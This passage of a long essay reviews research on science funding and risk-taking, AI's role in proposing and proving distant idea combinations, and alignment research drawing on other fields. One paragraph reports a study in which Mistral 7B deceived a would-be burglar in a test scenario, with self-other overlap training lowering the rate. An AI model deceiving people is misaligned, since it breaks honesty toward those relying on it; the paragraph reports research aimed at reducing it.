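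A 20% larger spread is more than the studies of novel papers suggest. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found 18% more dispersion among highly novel papers, but in the earlier example, with the average held constant, that widens the standard deviation by about 8%. Over 100 projects, this would offset a fall in the average of 0.2 standard deviations. Since published novel papers did better on average, any such fall would have to come from unpublished projects.

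But the bell curve probably understates the value of variance, because a few discoveries are worth far more than the rest. If the logarithm of quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 projects is typically about 12 times as good as the median one. Raising the standard deviation to 1.2 makes it about 20 times as good.

A hundred projects that all rely on the same doubtful assumption will tend to fail together, which removes much of the benefit of having so many. If the correlation between any two projects is 0.5, the best of the hundred is expected to be only about as good as the best of 16 independent projects.

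Someone also has to identify the best project. If people choose using a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, they can expect a project 1.25 standard deviations above the average, instead of the 2.51 they could expect with a perfect measure. Early citation counts could easily be that unreliable for novel work.

Variance has no advantage if every result goes into use, because the total benefit then depends on the average. It is a disadvantage if a bad result can do more harm than a good one does good, as when an experiment might release a dangerous organism, or if the weakest part decides the outcome. A spacecraft that fails when any of its 100 components fails is only as good as the worst of them, which should be 2.51 standard deviations below the average. If the average quality is 50, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 12 lowers the expected quality of the worst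 component from about 25 to 20.

### Tolerating early failure

A researcher is often like a funder with only one project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) describes the case of the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who proposed three projects in 1980 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. The reviewers liked the two that built on earlier work, but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. NIH awarded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop the third project.

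Capecchi put nearly all the effort into the project anyway. It succeeded within four years and led to a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. But Capecchi later wrote that NIH would have ended the funding if strong results hadn't arrived in time.

Gustavo Manso's economic model explains what kind of contract would make such a gamble reasonable. In the model, a researcher can use a familiar method with known odds or try a new one with unknown odds. Trying the new method gives the researcher information about whether it works, but that information is useful only if the researcher is still employed to act on it.

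For example, suppose a familiar method succeeds 60% of the time, while a new method has a 45% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Over two rounds, a researcher who sticks to the familiar method can expect 1.2 successes. One who tries the new method first, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6, or 1.23, which is slightly more.

Now suppose the funder cuts off anyone who fails in the first round. Starting with the new method gives only 0.9 expected successes, while the familiar method gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.96. Under this strict renewal rule, the researcher does better with the familiar method, even though starting with the new one would be better without the rule.

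Manso's solution is to tolerate early failure and reward late success. Tolerance alone would also protect someone who did no work, so the later reward has to be large enough to make the effort worthwhile. The funder may need to promise to keep paying after a failure, even if stopping would look sensible by then. Prompt feedback also helps, because it lets researchers abandon bad ideas sooner.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

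Azoulay and colleagues tested the model using the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder whose rules resemble Manso's contract. It appoints scientists for about five years at a time and lets them change direction, because it funds people rather than projects. Scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The standard NIH grant funds a specific project for three to five years, and the money stops if NIH doesn't renew it.

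HHMI's first review does seem lenient. It ended 15.5% of appointments, compared with 28.3% at the second review. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review but no more likely to pass the first.

The study followed 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended largely on NIH grants. The HHMI investigators were already more successful before their appointment, with an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prizewinners.

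To deal with this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier hits. They removed 4 investigators and 45 prizewinners who had no good match in the other group. They then gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled likely appointees and compared how much each group's output changed. The table shows this preferred estimate beside two simpler ones, with the regression coefficients converted into percentages.

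| Number of papers | HHMI against prizewinners, without matching | Change over time, without matching | Change over time, with matching (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +52% | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25% by citations | +67% | +24% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +162% | +44% | +97% |

The largest increase was in the top 1% by every method, but its size is uncertain. Given its standard error, the preferred estimate is compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 23% to more than 200%. Nintil, a blog that covers research on science funding, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

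The timing fits Manso's model. The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years, so a funder that judged the programme at that point would have seen no benefit. HHMI investigators began to do better only after four or five years.

The evidence that HHMI investigators took more risk is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower by citations than anything its author had published before the appointment. They report that HHMI investigators had 35% more flops, though their regressions imply between 31% and 41%, depending on the method. But people who publish more papers usually have more flops. In the matched comparisons, HHMI investigators had 31% to 37% more flops and about 25% more papers, so flops were only a slightly larger share of their work. They also had no clear increase in papers in the bottom quarter of the field.

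HHMI investigators changed direction more than prizewinners did. The overlap in keywords between their earlier and later papers was about 10% smaller. Their keywords were also newer to science, but by well under a year, and the average keyword was about 23 years old.

HHMI also gives its investigators more money, and per dollar of funding they didn't publish more papers than NIH grantees. The institute offers prestige and detailed feedback from eminent scientists too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Azoulay and colleagues think prestige had little effect, based on citations to papers written before the appointments. They accept that HHMI's selection panels may be good at finding people who were about to do exceptional work anyway.

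Expanding the programme could weaken it. HHMI chooses from a small elite, and reviewers would have less time for each scientist if they had many more to assess. NIH also has to spread money across institutions and justify its choices to Congress.

### Bad luck or too little work?

Tolerating failure has a drawback, since outsiders often can't tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because nobody worked hard on it. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that this uncertainty makes science more cautious than it should be.

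In their model, scientists choose how hard to work and how risky a project to take on, but their peers see only the results. If everyone received the same reward regardless of their results, nobody would have a reason to work. Peers therefore reward scientists who publish. But a risky project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, so the reward for publishing pushes scientists towards safe projects.

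Much larger rewards for major discoveries could restore the incentive to take risks, but many scientists would then do everything right and still receive almost nothing. People dislike risking their livelihoods, so a scientific community that sets its own rewards will choose a more equal system and accept slower progress.

In one numerical example, a project has a risk level *r* between 0 and 1. If the scientist works as hard as possible, the chance of a publishable result is 1 − *r*, and the average value of such a result is *r*. The expected value is therefore *r*(1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *r* is 0.5. Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, the expected value is about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower, because they take less risk and work less hard.

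Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists favor safe projects covers only the case in which effort affects the chance of publishing but not the value of what gets published. They find the same pattern in an example of the more general case. The model also assumes that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project. Real scientists can mix risky projects with safe ones, which should ease the problem.

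Manso's contract partly solves this problem because it lasts longer than one project. A researcher who fails early but later succeeds has shown that the early failure wasn't due to idleness. This works only if the funder waits and does not demand a good publication record before every new grant. Gross and Bergstrom point out that even programmes for risky research often ask applicants what their previous grants produced.

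Caution can spread among scientists without anyone being consciously timid. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulated laboratories competing for scientific credit over 1,000 rounds. Given enough time, each community ended up entirely cautious or entirely risk-taking. Risk-taking took over more often when successful risky work earned more credit.

Funders can face the same pressure to show results. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), Bergstrom mentions a European Research Council document that boasted that 80% of the projects in a high-risk programme had produced major advances. If that figure is right, the projects probably weren't very risky. Bergstrom also describes an exception to scientists' caution, a student who faced a terrible job market and decided to gamble aggressively because playing safe would almost certainly fail too. When only an outstanding result will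 get someone a job, variance appeals to the researcher as much as to the funder.

### What professors do after tenure

Tenure gives American professors an almost permanent tolerance of failure, which might encourage them to take more risks. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, covering the five years before tenure and the five years after. About two-thirds began at least one new topic after tenure, but nearly all also continued with an old one.

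Their papers became more likely to have tail novelty and less likely to be hits, defined as the top 5% for their subfield and year. The average number of hits per year also generally fell. This would disappoint a funder paying for variance, since extra risk is worthwhile only if it produces more or better successes. But the top 5% could be too broad a group to reveal a few exceptional papers.

The study can't show that tenure caused either change. Novelty rose gradually, without a sharp break in the year of tenure. The fall in hits could come from riskier projects, less effort or more administrative work, and an outside observer can't easily tell which. Idleness is not the general explanation, because publication rates stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, though they fell in fields such as economics and mathematics.

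When professors started a new topic after tenure, their papers on it were also more likely to be hits than their post-tenure papers on old topics. Both sets of papers were less likely to be hits than the ones they had written on the old topics before tenure. Perhaps the professors moved on because the old topics were running out of good questions.

### Would longer grants be enough?

Longer grants on their own may not change much. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant whose size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years) were chosen at random. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from five options, which included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

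Longer grants seemed to make professors more likely to choose riskier projects only if they had tenure, and had no such effect on average. Doubling a grant's length had an effect about seven percentage points larger for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that an untenured professor faces a career review too soon for a longer grant to help much. A funder who wants young researchers to take risks may therefore need to offer job security, or persuade universities to judge them differently.

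The amount of money also had small effects. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing projects and somewhat less likely to start in new directions. A professor offered $100,000 was about five percentage points more likely to choose new directions than one offered $2 million, but that difference was not statistically significant once Myers and Tham corrected for the number of effects they tested. Changing a grant by a realistic 15% to 30% shifted these choices by only one or two percentage points.

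The professors were answering questions about hypothetical grants, and they may behave differently with real ones. But their answers suggest that HHMI's results came more from the program as a whole, or from the researchers it chose, than from the length of its appointments. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last a year longer.

Funding people instead of projects may also make less difference than it seems to, because panels already look closely at the person. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (Research on Research Institute, 2025) describes an experiment by the Dutch Research Council in a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. Half of the panel members, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full proposals had no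 detectable effect on the rankings. Dropping them would save a lot of work, but it probably wouldn't lead these panels to choose bolder research.

Choosing the right people could still matter a great deal. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing existing money better among researchers would raise output as much as increasing current budgets by about 40%. They measure total output, so the gain is in the average and not necessarily in the best result. They also find it is often hard to predict which researchers have too much money or too little.

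### Golden tickets

Long grants encourage researchers to propose risky work, but they don't help if reviewers reject it. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel might turn down.

The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used this method since 2017. According to its *Villum Experiment 2025*, panels that decide by consensus may exclude potential breakthroughs that at first seem unripe, too risky or even naive. In the 2025 round, 21 reviewers independently scored anonymous proposals, three to each proposal. The foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* says that every reviewer could cast one decisive vote, and that the foundation tries to fund all proposals that receive one.

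In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) distinguishes two versions of the method. If reviewers use their tickets before they see anyone else's opinion, they may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. If they wait until after the discussion, they can use them on proposals the panel is about to reject, but they may become reluctant to do so when they hear that everyone else dislikes an idea.

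So far there is little evidence that golden tickets work. Each call produces only a few grants that the panel would not otherwise have made, so Feliciani expects it to take many years to collect enough cases. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany also uses golden tickets. The US National Science Foundation has worked on introducing them, but as of October 2025 no public report described its progress. In Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, 24 recipients of Villum's grants described mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. However, people who have just won an unconventional grant are likely to describe mainstream funding this way, and the Villum Foundation paid for the study.

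A ticket helps only when at least one reviewer loves the proposal. If reviewers usually all mark novel proposals down, as they did in the medical school experiment, many of those proposals will have no reviewer to champion them.

Each ticket also uses money that could have gone to a proposal just below the cut-off. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) argues that these runners-up are the better choice, but that depends on what the funder wants. Runners-up have support from the whole panel, so they may well do better on average, while a proposal that one expert loves and others dislike may be more likely to lead to something exceptional.

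### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among the rest. Funders that have used one include the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

The case for a lottery is strongest when reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that compared an ordinary panel with distributed review, in which applicants score one another's proposals without meeting. The two methods chose different proposals to fund from the same pool, even though both groups of reviewers gave similar weight to the criteria and put originality first. Stafford, who worked on the trial, concludes in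 *Distributed Peer Review* that selection is "fundamentally unstable" and involves a lot of luck, which an open lottery would at least make explicit.

But a lottery protects novel work only if that work first passes the quality threshold. Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals, 40 of them highly novel, and can pay for 20. If 60 proposals pass the threshold but only six of those are novel, a lottery among the 60 will fund two novel projects on average. Funding by rank might support none, if reviewers put all six near the bottom of the list. A lottery among all 200 would fund four novel projects on average.

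The lottery also discards information about the quality of proposals. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* argues that a simple lottery can fund a weaker proposal and reject a clearly stronger one. Funders could reduce this problem by accepting the few outstanding proposals directly and holding the draw among those that reviewers can't separate. But the proposals that reviewers find outstanding may be the safe ones, which would be a drawback for a funder interested in variance.

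### Small grants first

In staged funding, a funder starts many projects cheaply and then gives more money to the most promising ones. The Villum grants resemble a first stage because they pay for an exploratory phase of an untested idea.

Suppose a funder has $20 million, and a full project costs $1.1 million. It could fund 18 full projects, and the expected quality of the best would be 1.82 standard deviations above the average. Or it could spend $100,000 on each of 100 ideas and then give another $1 million to each of the ten that look best. If the first stage revealed each idea's true quality, the funder would find the best of the 100, with an expected quality 2.51 standard deviations above the average. If early results had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the expected best of the final ten would still be about 2.2 standard deviations above. If early results had no correlation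 with true quality, the figure would fall to 1.54, because the ten projects would in effect be chosen at random.

Staging is therefore worthwhile even when early results are fairly unreliable. In this example, it beats funding the 18 full projects once the correlation is above about 0.2. It works well for ideas that researchers can test with a cheap experiment, but poorly for those that need an expensive instrument before they produce any results.

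This arithmetic leaves out how researchers may respond to the checkpoints. If an early failure ends someone's funding, staging recreates the strict renewal rule in the Manso example, and people will propose ideas that are sure to look good at the first review. A funder could avoid this by ending failed projects but still funding the people who ran them. HHMI similarly lets its investigators move money from a failed approach to a new one. The first review would also have to look at the experiments themselves, since highly novel papers were behind on citations for their first two years.

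### Paying scientists to change topic

A funder can also try to create unusual combinations by paying researchers to move into a new area, but this is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that when NIH offered money for research on particular topics, whether biomedical scientists applied depended much more on the topic's similarity to their earlier work than on how much money was available. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% by similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

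From these decisions, Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that it would take about $4 million to make a 30% change in what a scientist works on worthwhile. Changes of that size were common in the data. By comparison, the standard NIH grant in 2007 averaged $225,000 a year in direct costs, or about $1.1 million over five years. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, described as "qualitatively small", takes four times the usual funds.

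Scientists may be right to ask for so much, because researchers tend to be much less successful when they move far from their earlier work. Myers notes that almost no major funder pays for the move itself, such as the time it takes to learn a new subject. Funders expect new results from nearly all grants.

The money does have some effect. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both differences faded after four to five years, which is a short time for a funder hoping for breakthroughs, since HHMI investigators had only begun to pull ahead by then.

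Targeted grants may still be good value. The published study found that they attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. But a funder who wants a distant combination, such as one trying to bring economists into AI alignment, can't rely on attracting people who already work on similar topics. It may be cheaper to pay for a collaboration in which each specialist keeps working on a familiar subject, since neither has to move all the way into a new one.

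## Does AI make distant combinations easier to find?

AI systems can now propose distant combinations at almost no cost, and in mathematics they can also turn some of them into finished proofs. There is much less evidence that they can identify which combinations are worth pursuing. Finding a combination, judging it and carrying it out are separate tasks. A language model trained on the literature of every field makes the first easier because it largely escapes the burden of knowledge that keeps human specialists apart, but that may not be enough to make unusual combinations common. If Weitzman was right that growth eventually depends on turning possible ideas into usable ones, a larger supply of possible ideas won't increase growth much by itself.

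### What happens when scientists use AI

Most of the evidence from published papers is about scientists who used AI to analyse data, not to suggest ideas. The largest study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. (One of them, James Evans, also co-wrote the study of surprising combinations described earlier.)

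To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model called BERT on articles from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. Experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, and BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many of these papers used older statistical methods. A paper whose idea came from a chatbot wouldn't be counted if the scientist didn't mention it.

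Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. They also took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others. Hao and colleagues still found gaps in papers and citations when they compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish the cause. Anyone with at least one AI paper counted as an AI user in the career data. People who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI, so part of the advantage may come from this definition.

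As a group, AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used another language model to give each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew batches of AI papers and other papers and measured the "diameter" of each batch. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, which tended to concentrate in areas with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

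Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their comparison doesn't fully support this. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, and the rest of science may have covered as wide a range of topics as ever. AI papers also share a lot of technical vocabulary, which could make their subjects look more alike than they are. And a narrow range of topics doesn't rule out unusual combinations, since a thousand papers that each joined machine learning to protein chemistry would all fall within the same narrow range.

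AI can also broaden research by supplying data that scientists lacked. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no sign so far that early drug development had also increased.

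Individual AI papers contain more unusual combinations, at least in their references. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't. After adjusting for features such as field, year and number of authors, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top 10% of their field for citing rarely paired sources. They were also 8.9 points more likely to be in the top 10% by citations over three years, but only 5 points more likely to introduce a phrase that was new to science and that later papers reused.

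The table divides AI papers by how they used AI. Each figure is the difference in percentage points from papers that didn't use it.

| | Applied an existing AI tool | Adapted AI to a problem | Developed AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for rarely paired sources | +19.1 | +12.0 | +10.3 |
| Introduced a new phrase | +2.3 | +10.2 | +7.3 |
| Top 10% by citations over three years | +7.5 | +12.0 | +8.4 |

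Papers that simply applied an existing tool had the most unusual references and the fewest new phrases. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that much of the novelty in references may be automatic. A biologist who runs image-recognition software on pictures of cells has to cite both computer science and biology, even if the idea is routine.

### Proposing combinations

Language models readily suggest combinations when asked for research ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gathered four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave the titles and abstracts of these works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. The need to connect separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12.1% of the ideas in the published papers, but for between 47.1%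 and 64.2% of the models' ideas.

Letting models reason for longer made their ideas more repetitive. The share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in one model and from 52.2% to 59.1% in another. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of ideas from two models and 2.4% of ideas from people. People more often proposed replacing one part of an existing method. The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled the idea in the real paper, so researchers who consult different models may still end up with similar combinations.

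The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human ideas had already survived research and peer review, while the models had one attempt. The models also worked from closely related papers, so most of the connections they proposed were probably between similar ideas.

In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) tested connections over longer distances. Their system, SciMuse, uses a map of 123,128 scientific concepts, with a link between any two that appear together in a paper's title or abstract. GPT-4 proposes a joint project for two researchers based on their recent papers and a pair of concepts from their work. At the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 of these suggestions from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). The average rating was 2.40, with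 about a quarter of the suggestions rated 4 or 5 and more than a third rated 1.

The map did not improve the ideas. Suggestions based on pairs of concepts predicted to attract many citations had an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for those based on random pairs and 2.41 when GPT-4 was given only the titles of the researchers' papers. Ratings also tended to fall as the distance between the two researchers' fields grew. This may only mean that the group leaders preferred familiar subjects, since a project with someone in a distant field is further from their own work.

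Gu and Krenn also asked seven PhD students to write ideas from the same kind of material, with ten minutes for each idea and no internet access. Six group leaders in physics-related fields rated the ideas without knowing their source. The average rating was 2.47 for the students' ideas, 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.58 for the newer GPT-5.2's, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models could therefore match ten minutes of a student's work, which makes combinations easier to find but doesn't improve the typical one.

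### Judging them

If three in four suggestions are unpromising, researchers need a way to find the rest. Gu and Krenn tested whether AI could do this. Given one idea that a group leader had rated 4 or 5 for interest and another rated lower, GPT-4o ranked the higher-rated one first 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small neural network trained on the group leaders' ratings scored 63%, but its top choice was a highly rated idea about half the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. This could save researchers some reading, though the ratings don't show whether the ideas were good.

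*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the best test of whether ideas are good. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, without revealing its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed blind. The table shows average scores out of 10.

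| | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

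Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Once results were available, reviewers focused more on whether the method worked and whether the experiments were sound. The AI system also tended to propose expensive studies with human participants, and in six projects the researchers replaced these with automatic tests. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the result.

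The way the system chose its ideas may have contributed to the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A tournament judged on written proposals will tend to favour ideas that sound better than they are, and this effect grows with the number of candidates. Making proposals easier to produce could therefore make judging them harder.

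The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and all were about ways of prompting language models. Newer models may do better, and results may differ in other subjects. People did all the practical work, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort today's AI agents could save at that stage.

### A geometry problem solved with number theory

Mathematics provides the clearest case of AI both finding a distant combination and carrying it out. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

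A grid can do better if you use a longer distance and then shrink the whole picture. The circle of radius 5 around a grid point passes through 12 other grid points, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². In a large grid, nearly every point therefore has 12 others exactly 5 units away. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. By choosing the distance carefully, Erdős reached about

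*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen in every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the extra term stays above a fixed value. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that this value can be 0.014, which The Decoder describes as about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles.

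The tools came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. If you treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, the grid becomes a number system with its own primes. The number of grid points on a circle depends on how the square of its radius factors into primes. Erdős used more and more primes within this system, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses an infinite sequence of richer number systems.

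Each of these systems forms a grid in many dimensions. The proof shows that the grid has very many steps that are exactly 1 unit long once you flatten it onto the plane, so each point has many partners at that distance. This works only if the systems can keep growing without their grids becoming too sparse. Number theorists already had a theory, named after Golod and Shafarevich, that guarantees such systems exist.

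Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, discuss why nobody had found the disproof before. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks a mathematician would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the right part of number theory. Sawin explains why a mathematician was so unlikely to expect other number systems to help. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives the same result, so there seems to be no reason to try a whole series of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems, but found the approach that eventually worked too daunting.

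Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the paper's nine authors would have found the counterexample if it had spent as much time searching as the authors spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. On this view, the model succeeded largely because it could try, with little effort, an approach that experts thought unlikely to work.

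AI companies can make many such attempts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a Google DeepMind team reported in May that its AI agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per attempt, that would be about $12,000 per solution. In August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had made ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Bloom and three other mathematicians have also built on the unit distance proof, using related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers.

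Wood criticises the AI's paper for not properly citing closely related earlier work. If AI systems often combine distant ideas without citing their sources, measures based on reference lists will miss those combinations.

Judging a promising combination is easier in mathematics than in most subjects, because experts can check a proof without running an experiment, while a biologist usually still has to run one. Daniel Litt, one of the nine authors, was quickly convinced that the unit distance proof was correct. But Wood warns that a successful proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed to have one and been wrong. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Software can do some of the checking. In January, a Cambridge undergraduate used an AI tool called Aristotle to confirm the logic of a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro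 had helped to find.

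## Should AI alignment expect breakthroughs from other fields?

Alignment researchers can expect useful ideas from other fields, but evidence about science in general is a weak guide to whether those ideas will make AI systems safe or arrive soon enough. Ideas from neuroscience, complexity theory and algebraic geometry have already led to substantial research programmes. Specialists in machine learning or statistics worked on all three ideas, and only the neuroscience idea has become a standard research tool.

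### The argument for neglected ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy that had worked on brain-computer interfaces, turned to alignment in 2023, planning to pursue neglected ideas. It argued that researchers had explored only a small fraction of the many plausible approaches. The popular ones might be local maxima, better than any similar approach but worse than some very different one. If so, refining them would never lead to the best approach, and the field needed to take "many shots on goal" with different ones.

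AE Studio listed ten such ideas, from using brain signals as feedback for training AI to lobbying governments for research funding. The first was to copy the mechanisms behind human empathy, since the brain is a system that already often cares about others. AE Studio suspects that alignment researchers overlooked this partly because most of them come from mathematics and computer science and rarely encounter current cognitive science.

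The empathy idea did lead to experiments. Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models to represent themselves and other people in similar ways, which they call self-other overlap. In one test, a model had to tell a would-be burglar which room to search. After the training, Mistral 7B, a small model, answered deceptively 17.2% of the time, down from 73.6%. The effect is large, but the scenario was simple and artificial, and deception in it is easy to spot.

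AE Studio also reports that fewer than one in ten of the leading alignment researchers it surveyed thought today's methods would solve the core problem before AI reaches human-level generality. Even if those researchers are typical, their doubts about current methods are no reason to think that neuroscience will do better.

Resolution, a non-profit launched in June 2026, argues that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Experiments show how a model behaves in situations that researchers control, but Resolution also wants theories that explain why the same behaviour should carry over to situations they can't control. This argument supports using certain kinds of mathematics and computer science, but not distant ideas in general.

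### The argument for machine-learning expertise

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that safety methods are hard to plan in advance and need repeated testing, and that some problems may appear only in very capable models. On this view, an outsider's theory is of little use until someone who can train and test large models turns it into an experiment.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives another reason for doubt. Researchers in chess, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human expertise into their programs, which were then outperformed by general methods that made better use of growing computing power. An alignment method built on psychology could be outperformed in the same way. AE Studio argues instead that ideas from the brain have generally helped AI research. The history of neural networks supports both views, since they began as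 a loose imitation of the brain but succeeded because they improve with more data and computing power.

AE Studio applies a similar test to other people's ideas. In the comments on AE Studio's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, a reader proposed a new kind of language model designed to keep track of the people it talks to. AE Studio replied that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason", and that if the design couldn't compete with leading models, safety methods that depended on it probably wouldn't transfer to the models that pose the greatest risks.

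Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is more encouraging about newcomers. It says that many researchers have switched into safety and done impactful work, but not how different their previous fields were. Someone who goes from image recognition to AI safety keeps most of their skills, so the pivot penalty should be much smaller than for a biologist who has to learn machine learning first.

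Much of this disagreement is about what alignment lacks. Engineers will contribute most if researchers already have roughly the right ideas and need to make them work on large models. But if nobody yet has a concept that would work on systems more capable than people, better engineering won't produce one.

### Sparse coding and the insides of language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to rebuild small patches of photographs from a set of learned patterns, using only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns it learned were short edges at particular angles, much like those that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. This suggested that the brain, too, might represent an image with a few active cells out of many.

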